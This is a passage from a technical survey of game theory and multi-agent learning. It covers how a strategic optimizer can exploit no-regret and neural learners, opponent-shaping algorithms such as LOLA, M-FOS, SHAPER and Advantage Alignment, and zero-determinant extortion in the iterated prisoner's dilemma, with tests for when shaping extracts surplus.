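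Both theorems are about worst cases in games where the number of actions grows, even if very slowly, with the number of rounds. For small games, the counting table of Ahmadi and colleagues still gives an exact plan against any learner whose choices depend only on how often the optimizer has played each action, which includes multiplicative weights with a fixed rate. For 1,000 rounds, the table has half a million entries with two optimizer actions, about 170 million with three, and about $3\times10^{23}$ with ten. Assos and colleagues list other cases with efficient methods: games with two actions on each side, learners with a short memory, and structured settings such as auctions and contracts. These structured settings include many of the markets where people already use learning algorithms.

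Simple strategies for the optimizer can perform badly. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a game in which an optimizer that always best responds to the learner's next move earns 1 per round. By alternating between its two actions, it could instead earn $B$ every second round, where $B$ can be arbitrarily large. In another of their games, the optimizer earns a reward only after it has brought several of the learner's running totals exactly back to zero. This takes 31 rounds of preparation when the payoffs are built from the primes 2, 3 and 5, and about 10 billion when they are built from the first ten primes, so no short repeating cycle comes close to the best plan. That construction relies on a learner that reacts to tiny differences between totals, and a learner that randomizes would be less sensitive to them.

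Planning in a zero-sum game is easy only when the learner uses a no-regret rule. Ahmadi and colleagues show that even a constant fraction of the best possible payoff is hard to guarantee against a learner that plays whichever action has done best so far.

To exploit a learner, an optimizer needs a plan that does better than its best commitment, but the plan need not be near-optimal. None of these theorems shows that finding such a plan is hard in a particular game, and the plan for the three-action game took only a few lines of arithmetic.

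### Gains that grow in total and shrink per round

In a zero-sum game, the learner's total regret caps the optimizer's *surplus*, which is the optimizer's total payoff minus $T$ times the value of the game. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows how much of this maximum the optimizer can collect against *regularized learners*, which choose the mixed strategy with the best past total after subtracting a penalty that discourages extreme choices. Multiplicative weights is one example. With a constant learning rate $\eta$, the surplus has two sources.

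One is the learner's initial ignorance. The optimizer repeats its minimax strategy and profits while the learner still gives some probability to inferior replies. Suppose a multiplicative-weights learner has two actions, and one of them is worse by $\Delta$ per round against this strategy. Its relative weight after $t$ rounds is $e^{-\eta\Delta t}$, and the surplus adds up to roughly

$$\int_0^\infty \Delta\,\frac{e^{-\eta\Delta t}}{1+e^{-\eta\Delta t}}\,dt = \frac{\ln 2}{\eta}.$$

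The optimizer's total surplus does not depend on the size of the learner's mistake, because the learner corrects a larger mistake sooner. With $\eta = 0.01$, the optimizer collects about 69 units in total. In general, the surplus is proportional to the number of inferior replies divided by $\eta$.

The other source of gain is the learner's delay, which the stronger party can exploit even when no reply is inferior. Consider a penalty kick in which a goal gives the kicker 1 and the goalkeeper −1, and a save reverses these payoffs. The goalkeeper uses multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.01$. After a first kick to the left, he dives left with probability 0.505. The kicker then shoots right and gains 0.01 on average, and this second kick makes the goalkeeper's total payoffs for the two dives equal again. By alternating, she gains an average of about $\eta$ on every second kick.

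| Kicks | Learning rate ($1/\sqrt{T}$) | Total surplus | Surplus per kick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.0005 |

The stronger party's total gain grows without limit, but the average per round goes to zero, so these gains are consistent with the rule that a no-regret learner concedes nothing per round in the long run. The rule requires the learning rate to fall as the horizon $T$ grows. A goalkeeper who kept it at 0.1 would lose about 0.05 per kick forever, so he would not be a no-regret learner. A lower rate reduces the gain from alternating but prolongs the initial mistakes, and the learner minimizes the combined loss with a rate of about $1/\sqrt{T}$.

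Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that alternation works with high probability in random zero-sum games, though the surplus they can guarantee shrinks as the number of actions grows. Alternation also depends on play in separate rounds. If the learner updated continuously, the optimizer's total payoff would depend only on its average mixture, so timing would not increase it. The optimizer would then only need to choose one mixture, and *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* gives a fast algorithm for doing so.

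Real learners often work from noisy estimates and lower their learning rates during play. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, find that this protects them mainly against the passive method. Under fairly general conditions, an optimizer that repeats one strategy, chosen without regard to the game's length, earns a surplus that never exceeds a fixed bound, however many rounds are played. Alternation still works if the learner's choices remain sensitive enough to small changes in its totals, and the optimizer's surplus is then proportional to the sum of the learning rates over all rounds.

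The optimizer can also exploit a learner that settles on a mixture other than its equilibrium strategy. Suppose the kicker is so much better on the left that a goalkeeper playing his equilibrium strategy would dive left 80% of the time. When the kicker uses her minimax mixture, both dives are equally good, and a multiplicative-weights goalkeeper with tied totals and unbiased noise dives each way about half the time. The kicker can then gain by shooting left slightly more often than her mixture prescribes. The excess must stay small because the goalkeeper will respond by diving left more often, and over the game she can take on the order of $1/\eta$ extra left kicks. She needs to know the learner's rule and its average response under the noise, but not the noise itself. With a learning rate that falls like $1/\sqrt{t}$, her surplus grows like $\sqrt{T}$, as it did without noise.

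### Facing two learners at once

All of this assumes one learner. With two, the optimizer's result also depends on how they coordinate with each other. In an example from *Playing against no-regret players*, one learner chooses Top or Bottom and the other Left or Right. Each gets 1 at (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right), and 0 otherwise. The optimizer has only one action, and its payoffs are these:

| | Left | Right |
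|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 0 |

The game between the learners has three Nash equilibria, and the optimizer averages 0 in each, so its Stackelberg value is 0 even if it assumes the worst equilibrium. But two no-regret learners can cycle through (Top, Left), (Bottom, Right) and (Bottom, Left) forever, which gives the optimizer an average of −1/3. Neither learner has regret, or even swap regret, a stricter standard, because neither can gain by replacing one of its actions with the other.

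The cycle is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which the players' choices can depend on each other in ways that independent mixing does not allow. Against no-swap-regret learners, an optimizer can still secure the best value obtainable by committing to a strategy and then facing the worst correlated equilibrium. Here that value is exactly −1/3. The example is extreme because the optimizer has no choices to make, so it does not show how often a real optimizer would lose this way. Facing several learners can also help the optimizer, because it can sometimes jointly manipulate a group of no-swap-regret learners that it could not manipulate individually.

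### What more capability can change

| | Favours exploitation | Limits or defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner's payoffs** | Known, or readable from its updates | Unknown, and its behaviour is the same under different payoffs |
| **Learner's rule** | Mean-based, with at least three actions | No swap regret, or no regret with only two actions |
| **Learner's long memory** | The optimizer knows the payoffs | The optimizer must discover them by experiment |
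| **Type of game** | General-sum, where gains can grow in proportion to the rounds | Zero-sum, where total surplus is at most the learner's regret |
| **Size of game** | Few actions, or a structure such as an auction | Many actions and no useful structure |
| **Noise** | Its average effect is known, or the learner stays responsive | The optimizer only repeats a fixed strategy |
| **Number of learners** | One | Several, coordinating in ways that hurt the optimizer |

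A more capable optimizer can infer payoffs from fewer observations, recognize which learning rule it faces and plan further ahead. This helps most when the obstacle is practical, such as a noisy learner that uses a familiar rule or a game slightly too large for a weaker planner. The advantage shrinks quickly as games grow, since going from two actions to three multiplied the size of the planning table by more than 300.

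Better inference doesn't help the stronger party when the learner's behaviour carries no information about its payoffs, as in the two games where the learner always played Right. More computation also doesn't raise the limit on the stronger party's long-run average payoff per round. That limit is the Stackelberg value against a single learner with no swap regret, and the value of the game against any no-regret learner in a zero-sum game.

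## Opponent-shaping algorithms and what regret theory says about them

In machine learning, the weaker party is usually a neural network rather than a rule that adds up past payoffs. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation and is set by adjustable numbers called parameters. A *naive learner* updates its parameters by *gradient ascent*. After each batch of play, it moves them a small step in the direction that most increases its own return, treating the other agent as a fixed part of its environment. Opponent-shaping algorithms try to influence the steps that such a learner takes.

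Most experiments use the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Two naive learners that train together almost always end up defecting.

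### Looking one update ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced opponent shaping with an algorithm called LOLA. Write $V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ for agent 1's expected return when the two agents have parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. A naive learner increases $V^1$ directly. A LOLA agent instead increases

$$V^1\bigl(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\eta\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\bigr),$$

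which is its return after agent 2 has taken one naive step of size $\eta$. For small steps, and with $\delta$ as agent 1's own step size, this leads to the update

$$\Delta\theta_1=\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\bigl(\nabla_{\theta_2}V^1\bigr)^{T}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2.$$

The first term is the naive step. In the shaping term, $\nabla_{\theta_2}V^1$ shows which changes in agent 2's parameters would benefit agent 1, and the mixed second derivative shows how changes in agent 1's parameters alter agent 2's next step. Their product moves agent 1 towards policies that make agent 2 learn behaviour that benefits agent 1.

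To see the effect in a simple case, suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability $y$. Agent 1 cooperates with probability $p$ if agent 2 has just cooperated and $q$ if it has just defected. In the long run agent 1 cooperates with probability $x=q+(p-q)y$, and agent 2 averages $-2+2x-y$. Agent 2 therefore gains by cooperating more often whenever $p$ exceeds $q$ by more than one half. If all three probabilities start at one half, the naive term pushes both $p$ and $q$ down at rate 0.5, because cooperation lowers agent 1's own payoff. The shaping term pushes $p$ up and $q$ down at rate $4\eta$. Once $\eta$ exceeds 1/8, $p$ rises and $q$ falls, which moves agent 1 toward *tit-for-tat*, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

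Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. The LOLA agents' play matched tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the naive learners. When a LOLA agent faced a naive learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the naive learner got −1.54, so both did better than naive learners did against each other.

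LOLA needs to know the other agent's parameters, payoffs and step size. The agents can estimate the parameters from observed behaviour, but this weakens the effect. In the Coin Game, where taking a coin of the other player's colour deducts 2 points from that player, LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters and about 60% when they estimated them. *COLA* (2022) adds that LOLA's model of its opponent is wrong whenever the opponent is not a naive learner, which includes every case where two LOLA agents meet.

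### Treating the whole course of learning as one game

LOLA plans for a single update. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, an algorithm that plans over many updates by playing a larger game on top of the original one. In each move of the larger game, the M-FOS agent, or shaper, chooses a whole policy for the next match. The agents play the match, the shaper receives its return, and the opponent updates by its own learning rule. The shaper then observes the policies just played and chooses its next one. After 100 updates the run ends, and a standard reinforcement-learning method or a genetic algorithm adjusts how the shaper chooses policies to raise its total return over a run. The shaper needs no formula for how the opponent learns, but it needs many complete practice runs against opponents of the same kind.

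Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14. These payoffs imply that the learner cooperated about 95% of the time and M-FOS about 40%. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between defecting and a policy that rewarded cooperation just enough to keep it going.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. Foerster and colleagues had found that a version of LOLA that anticipates LOLA's own update gains nothing against it, which had suggested that LOLA was hard to exploit. The version of M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm found the exploit, but the version trained with reinforcement learning scored −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02, close to mutual cooperation. The outcome also depends on the training partner. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly exploits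 its opponent when it trains against naive learners, but that two M-FOS agents that train against each other learn to reciprocate.

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) simplified M-FOS in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. In larger environments, M-FOS uses one network to play and another to adjust the policy between matches. Their algorithm, SHAPER, uses a single network that keeps its memory across matches until the end of a run, so it can react to moves within a match and track how the opponent changes across matches. Against a learner trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, SHAPER averaged −0.1 and the learner −2.8. In the same test, M-FOS averaged −0.6 and the learner −2.3.

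Khan and colleagues also found that high scores in the Coin Game can be misleading. A trained agent could take all the coins before a beginner reached any, so it prevented the beginner from learning instead of shaping what it learned. The positions of agents and coins also reveal recent moves, so a simple shaper with no memory did about as well as SHAPER.

### Reweighting the gradient

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a small change in ordinary policy-gradient training. An action's *advantage* is how much more return it brings than the agent's policy averages in that situation. Standard training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage $A^1_t$ with

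$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Bigl(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Bigr)A^2_t,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the other agent's advantage, $\beta$ sets the strength of shaping and $\gamma$ discounts over time. Suppose an action costs agent 1 an advantage of 1 and gives agent 2 an advantage of 3, with $\beta\gamma=0.3$. If agent 1's discounted past advantages add up to 2, the new value is $-1+0.3\times2\times3=0.8$, and agent 1 becomes more likely to take this generous action. If they add up to −2, the value is −2.8 and agent 1 becomes less likely to take it.

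Duque and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the other agent learns to maximize its return and that its probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value. Agent 1 can then influence the other agent by changing the values of its actions. Under certain conditions on the parameters, LOLA's shaping term takes a similar form. Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. This keeps the algorithm stable, but the term therefore can't move two agents away from mutual defection if they are exactly at that equilibrium.

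The main test was Commons Harvest, where seven agents eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the next-best method 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may score lower. Advantage Alignment needs the other agents' rewards to estimate their advantages.

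Advantage Alignment has since become a common choice for larger problems. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied it to a simulated economy of companies and investors facing climate risk. They first had to multiply the effect of climate mitigation spending by 70, because the original settings created hardly any conflict between private and collective interests. With that change, Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than PPO agents.

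### Learning the update rule itself

People designed all of these update rules except the ones in M-FOS and SHAPER, where the learning happens inside a network. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate update rule, DUOS, that an agent can apply to its own policy. After each 20-round match, the rule takes in how often each of five situations arose, what both players did, and the agent's own rewards and payoff matrix. It outputs how much to raise or lower the odds of cooperating in each situation.

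Training consisted of many "lifetimes" of 100 matches, each starting from a random policy. About 40% of the opponents were copies of DUOS, another 40% were naive learners, and the rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Later training added opponents built to exploit the current rule. When DUOS is used, the rule stays fixed and is never given the opponent's parameters, payoffs or learning rule.

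When DUOS played a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, both began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Against a copy of itself, DUOS reached 99.8% mutual cooperation. Lee and colleagues then reran the games against the naive learner with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, and the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds.

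This control helps separate steering from commitment. The final policy didn't produce the learner's cooperation on its own, so the sequence of policies before it must have mattered. But Lee and colleagues didn't compare the sequence with the best fixed policy, which could do much better than the one DUOS ended with.

DUOS ranked first on average over five games, with a normalized score of 0.815 against 0.713 for SHAPER. In the Coin Game, though, the rule DUOS learned was almost identical to an ordinary policy gradient, so it did little shaping there. The tournament left out Advantage Alignment because the reimplementation failed to match the published results, so we can't tell from the ranking whether DUOS is better than Advantage Alignment.

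### Why a no-regret learner keeps defecting

Most of the theorems in the earlier sections are about learners that choose among single actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, no optimizer can shape such a learner into lasting cooperation if the learner has no regret. Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by exactly 1 in every round, whatever the optimizer does, so its external regret equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated. For its average regret to go to zero, the share of rounds in which it cooperates must also go to zero. A multiplicative-weights learner with a learning rate of 0.1 cooperates with probability below 1% after 50 rounds. The optimizer can then do no better than defect as well and get −2.

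LOLA's formula gives the same answer. If each agent's policy is one fixed probability of cooperating, agent 2's return is $-2+2x-y$. Its slope in $y$ is −1 for every $x$, so the mixed derivative is zero and LOLA's shaping term disappears.

The shaping experiments succeed because their agents choose policies that react to past moves, and their learners judge a policy by its return over a whole match. When agent 1 plays tit-for-tat, cooperating lowers agent 2's payoff by 1 in the current round but raises it by 2 in the next. Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns −100 and always defecting earns −198. Yet the cooperator has an external regret of 100 over single actions, because external regret is calculated as if agent 1 would have kept cooperating even if agent 2 had defected.

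Regret theory can cover these learners if each match counts as one round and each policy counts as one action. The optimizer can then commit to a policy just as it committed to a mixed strategy before. For example, it could cooperate 51% of the time after the learner cooperates and never after the learner defects. Each time the learner cooperates, it lowers its own payoff by 1 but gains 1.02 on average from the optimizer's response, so in a long match its best response is always to cooperate. The optimizer then gets −0.51 on average and the learner gets −1.98.

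No commitment can do much better. The learner can guarantee itself −2 by always defecting, so a learner with no regret over policies averages at least −2 in the long run. For the learner to get that much, the optimizer must cooperate at least half as often as the learner does, which means the optimizer can average at most −0.5.

| Stronger party and learner | Stronger party's payoff | Learner's payoff | Learner's loss compared with a guaranteed −2 |
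|---|---|---|---|
| 51% commitment, best-responding learner | −0.51 | −1.98 | none |
| M-FOS, naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 | 0.14 |
| SHAPER, PPO learner | −0.1 | −2.8 | 0.8 |

M-FOS did about as well against its naive learner as a simple commitment would do against a perfect best responder. SHAPER did much better than any commitment could, but only because its learner did far worse than it would have done by always defecting. Learners also did worse than they could have guaranteed in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which a player can secure an average of 0 by choosing at random. SHAPER won 0.9 per round against a PPO learner, and M-FOS won 0.20 against a naive learner. Over the runs tested, these learners had substantial regret even when whole policies count as actions. A no-regret learner could also lose this much for a while, but not indefinitely.

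Lu and colleagues attribute the naive learner's low score to its slow updates, which don't reach the best response before M-FOS changes its policy again. They also tested M-FOS against a learner that is given M-FOS's next policy in advance and plays an approximate best response to it. Against this learner, M-FOS averaged −0.71, below the limit of −0.5, as the theory predicts for a learner with almost no regret.

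### Counting the opponent's reaction

*Policy regret* is a measure that allows for the opponent's reaction. It compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by using one policy throughout, if the opponent had responded to that policy. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines it for opponents with limited memory, whose behaviour depends only on the learner's last $m$ policies. Once the learner has used a policy $\pi$ for $m$ matches in a row, such an opponent settles on a fixed response $R_\infty(\pi)$. If $V$ is the learner's return and $g_t$ is the opponent's actual policy in match $t$, policy regret is

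$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}V\bigl(\pi,R_\infty(\pi)\bigr)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}V(\pi_t,g_t).$$

The difference from external regret can be very large. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 1. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, so after 100 rounds each has an external regret of 40. But if regret takes the other player's reactions into account, a player can gain only by defecting in the last round, when the other can no longer retaliate, so the regret is at most 0.4 however long the game lasts.

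*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that a learner sometimes cannot keep both external regret and policy regret low, even when the environment has a short memory. Against tit-for-tat with the usual payoffs, for example, a learner that cooperates has an external regret of 1 per round, and one that defects has a policy regret of about 1 per round. The same paper shows that two players can both achieve low policy regret if they use certain no-external-regret algorithms, so whether the two goals conflict depends on how the other side reacts.

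Without a limit on the opponent's memory, no learner can guarantee low policy regret. Suppose one partner cooperates forever if the learner cooperates in the first round and never cooperates again if it defects, while another partner does the reverse. The learner can't know in advance which partner it faces, and either first move would permanently lose the cooperation of one of them. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) studies regret against adaptive partners of this general kind, under the name *adaptive regret*.

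Low policy regret doesn't guarantee a good payoff either. Against the 51% commitment, a learner that always cooperates has no policy regret, yet it gets only −1.98, barely more than it would get from mutual defection. A learner that takes its opponent's reactions into account can reach cooperation that a no-regret learner over single actions would miss, but this also makes it responsive to an opponent that offers very little in return.

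### Which guarantees survive with neural networks

The two literatures differ in almost every part of the problem.

| | Who the learner is | What the stronger party knows | Horizon | Benchmark | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regret theory** | A no-regret or mean-based rule, usually over single actions | The learner's payoffs and, for steering, its type of rule | The whole game, as its length grows | Stackelberg value | Upper and lower limits on payoff per round |
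| **LOLA** | A naive learner | Its parameters (or estimates), payoffs and step size | One update | Pairs of naive learners | None on payoffs |
| **M-FOS and SHAPER** | Whatever learner they train against | Its policy or past play, after many practice runs | A run of many updates | Scores of other algorithms | None on payoffs |
| **Advantage Alignment** | An agent that favours actions with higher value | Its rewards | Discounted future returns | Scores of other algorithms | Leaves Nash equilibria unchanged |
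| **DUOS** | Naive learners, copies of itself, fixed strategies and exploiters | Its moves, after training with fuller information | 100 matches in training | Tournament scores | None on payoffs |

Limits that follow from simple arithmetic on the payoffs apply to any learner, including a neural network. For example, the learner's regret caps the stronger party's gains in zero-sum games, and in the prisoner's dilemma the stronger party can average more than −0.5 only if the learner averages less than −2. Experimenters can therefore measure a neural network's regret and use it to calculate an upper bound on what any shaper could have gained.

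The guarantee that regret will shrink doesn't carry over to neural networks. The usual proofs for gradient ascent assume that the learner's return is a concave function of its parameters, so that small improvements can't leave it stuck at a suboptimal local maximum. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption. A network may never find the best response to a fixed policy, so the optimizer is also no longer guaranteed the Stackelberg value by committing to one.

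The steering plans for mean-based learners may also fail, because they rely on the learner keeping a running total of each action's payoff, while a policy-gradient learner only makes local changes to its current policy. Policy-regret guarantees are of limited use too, because they assume an opponent with a short memory, and SHAPER's memory lasts a whole run.

A direct test would be to train shapers against learners whose regret is known. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that remembers only the last round has 32 deterministic policies, since it chooses between two actions in five situations. One learner could use multiplicative weights over these policies, another could use Blum and Mansour's method for low swap regret, and a third could be a neural network trained by gradient ascent. After each match, the first two learners would receive the payoff that each policy would have earned against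 the shaper's policy. The experimenters would train a separate M-FOS or SHAPER agent against each learner, in runs of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 matches.

As the runs get longer, the first two learners should average at least −2, and the shaper should get no more than −0.5 against them. Theory makes no such prediction for the neural network, so the experiment would test whether its regret shrinks with time or the shaper can keep exploiting it.

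The three-action game of Deng and colleagues can show what low swap regret adds. The prisoner's dilemma can't, because low external regret is already enough to limit the shaper to −0.5. In a long enough run of the three-action game, a shaper that has learned to steer should earn close to 0.99 per round against multiplicative weights over single actions, and close to 0 against a learner with no swap regret. If the shaper also gains more against neural networks with higher measured swap regret, then regret theory is a useful guide to how exploitable those networks are.

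## Shaping that builds cooperation and shaping that extracts surplus

When LOLA played a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, both did better than two naive learners do against each other. When SHAPER played a PPO learner, the learner would have been better off defecting in every round. Both algorithms influence what another agent learns to raise the shaper's return, so the shaper's score alone can't show whether the other agent gained or lost.

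### Tests for extraction

*Extraction* is shaping that raises the shaper's payoff but leaves the other party worse off than it would be without shaping. Experimenters can test for it by replacing the shaper with a naive learner, rerunning the game and comparing the other party's payoffs. LOLA passes this *no-shaping test*, but M-FOS fails it because its partner averaged −2.14, compared with −1.98 for naive learners playing each other.

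The *security test* compares the other party's payoff with what it could guarantee itself whatever the shaper did. M-FOS fails this test too, because its partner could have secured −2. The two tests give different results for the mean-based buyer whose seller varied the terms. It lost almost everything a fixed price would have left it, but never fell below the 0 it could guarantee itself. A learner needs to know only its own payoffs to notice that it has fallen below its guarantee, but it can't easily notice a loss relative to unshaped play because it never sees the unshaped game.

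Both tests cover only the players. The *third-party test* is whether the players gain by harming someone outside the game. The prisoner's dilemma has no outsiders, so experiments on it can't test for this.

### Extortion with four probabilities

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called them *zero-determinant strategies*, because their proof sets the determinant of a matrix to zero. Write $s_X$ and $s_Y$ for the average payoffs of players X and Y, and $P$ for the payoff from mutual defection. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) defines a $\chi$-extortion strategy as one with which X enforces

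$$s_X - P = \chi\,(s_Y - P), \qquad \chi > 1.$$

X's gain over mutual defection is then always $\chi$ times Y's gain.

X needs to remember only the last round. Let $p_{CC}$, $p_{CD}$, $p_{DC}$ and $p_{DD}$ be the probabilities that X cooperates after each outcome, with X's own move first, and let $v_{CC}$ and so on be the long-run shares of rounds with each outcome. X cooperates in a share $v_{CC}+v_{CD}$ of all rounds. Counting the same cooperation by what happened one round earlier gives $p_{CC}v_{CC}+p_{CD}v_{CD}+p_{DC}v_{DC}+p_{DD}v_{DD}$. In the long run the two counts must agree, so

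$$(p_{CC}-1)\,v_{CC}+(p_{CD}-1)\,v_{CD}+p_{DC}\,v_{DC}+p_{DD}\,v_{DD}=0.$$

Y's behaviour changes the shares, but the equation still holds, so X can choose the four coefficients to enforce the relation it wants. If X sets each one to $\phi\,[(x-P)-\chi(y-P)]$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two payoffs for that outcome and $\phi$ is a small positive number, the sum becomes $\phi\,[(s_X-P)-\chi(s_Y-P)]$. Since the sum is zero, the extortion equation follows.

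This example uses $\chi=3$, $\phi=1/26$ and the common payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator.

| Last round (X, Y) | $x-1$ | $y-1$ | $(x-1)-3(y-1)$ | Divided by 26 | X cooperates next with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| X cooperates, Y defects | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
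| X defects, Y cooperates | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(In the first two rows the coefficient is the probability minus 1, so the last column adds 1.)

If Y always defects, play ends in mutual defection and each player gets 1. Y can raise its average above 1 only by raising X's average three times as much. If Y adjusts its policy towards higher long-run returns, it therefore moves towards full cooperation. When Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds and defects in 4/11. Y then gets $3\times7/11=21/11$, or about 1.91, and X gets $3\times7/11+5\times4/11=41/11$, or about 3.73.

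X does not adapt or plan while this happens, so its strategy is a commitment. The strategy works on learners that judge a whole policy by its return over many rounds, but not on a no-regret learner over single actions, which would keep defecting.

The same formula also produces a fair strategy. With $\chi=1$ and $\phi=1/5$ it gives probabilities of 1, 0, 1 and 0, which is tit-for-tat. One parameter therefore separates reciprocity from extortion:

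| $\chi$ | X's payoff | Payoff of a fully cooperating Y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 |
| Limit as $\chi$ grows | 4.33 | 1 | 5.33 |

Extortion in this sense does not always count as extraction. Two naive learners would have ended up defecting and received 1 each, and 1 is also the most that Y can guarantee itself, so Y's payoff of 1.91 passes both the no-shaping test and the security test. The objection is that the extortioner takes three quarters of the joint gain. But if Y would otherwise have met a partner that reciprocates, it would have received 3. The extortioner then leaves Y about 1.09 per round worse off, which does count as extraction.

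Payoffs are also better evidence of extortion than the form of the strategy. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the definition of extortion requires an exact algebraic relationship between the cooperation probabilities. A slight change to one probability can put a strategy outside the definition while barely changing either player's payoff.

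An opponent that understands what X is doing can also refuse to cooperate. Refusing lowers Y's payoff by 0.91 per round and X's by 2.73, which may be enough to make X offer better terms. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) compares this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it. Refusal can only help if X still adapts. If X has fixed its strategy, Y's best reply is to accept.

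### When two extortioners meet

If both players use the strategy with $\chi=3$, each player's gain over mutual defection must be three times the other's. Both gains must therefore be zero, so each player gets 1. Neither ever cooperates after mutual defection, so once they reach it they stay there.

Extortion does badly in a population where it is common. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) showed that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) adds that a generous strategy may earn more in total than an extortionate one because its opponents do better, even though it leaves them a larger share.

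Two agents that are still learning can escape this deadlock. Each faces a policy that rewards cooperation, though not generously, and would get 1.91 instead of 1 by cooperating fully. Learning to increase its own return therefore leads each agent to cooperate more. Two naive learners that start from random policies lack this incentive, because neither responds strongly enough to the other's cooperation to make it worthwhile. A naive learner also has no reason to become that responsive, because the benefit comes mainly from changing what its partner learns later, which a naive learner ignores.

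Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues tested this account step by step in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024). They used the same prisoner's dilemma with 2 added to every payoff, so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0. Each agent had five probabilities of cooperating, and they computed the gradients exactly. A *learning-aware agent*, which takes into account that the other agent is learning, developed an extortionate policy against naive learners even when it started from pure defection. Zero-determinant extortion strategies closely fitted the learned policies but not random ones. When two of these extortionate agents then trained against each other, their policies became cooperative.

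Learning-aware agents trained only with each other stayed in mutual defection. An agent in such a group can't watch anyone else learn, so it gets no signal that rewarding cooperation would bring more of it. Adding naive learners to the group supplies this signal. An agent that always defects can then improve its return by sometimes cooperating with a learner that has just cooperated, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Even when Meulemans and colleagues started agents with only a 1% probability of cooperating in each situation, the agents in the mixed group escaped defection. They quickly learned to shape the naive learners and took somewhat longer to cooperate fully with each other.

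The same account explains why pairs of LOLA agents cooperate when each looks a few naive updates ahead but, as Meulemans and colleagues found, fall into low payoffs when each looks 20 updates ahead. Each agent plans against an imagined naive learner. This learner stays close to the real opponent over a few updates but becomes a less accurate model over 20, because the real opponent is also a shaper and is harder to influence. With the longer look-ahead, both agents therefore make demands that neither accepts. They had not simply learned to defect, since when the experimenters froze one agent's policy and trained a new naive learner against it, the policy extorted the learner. Mixing in the ordinary gradient against the real opponent raised the agents' payoffs.

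### Learning-aware policy gradients

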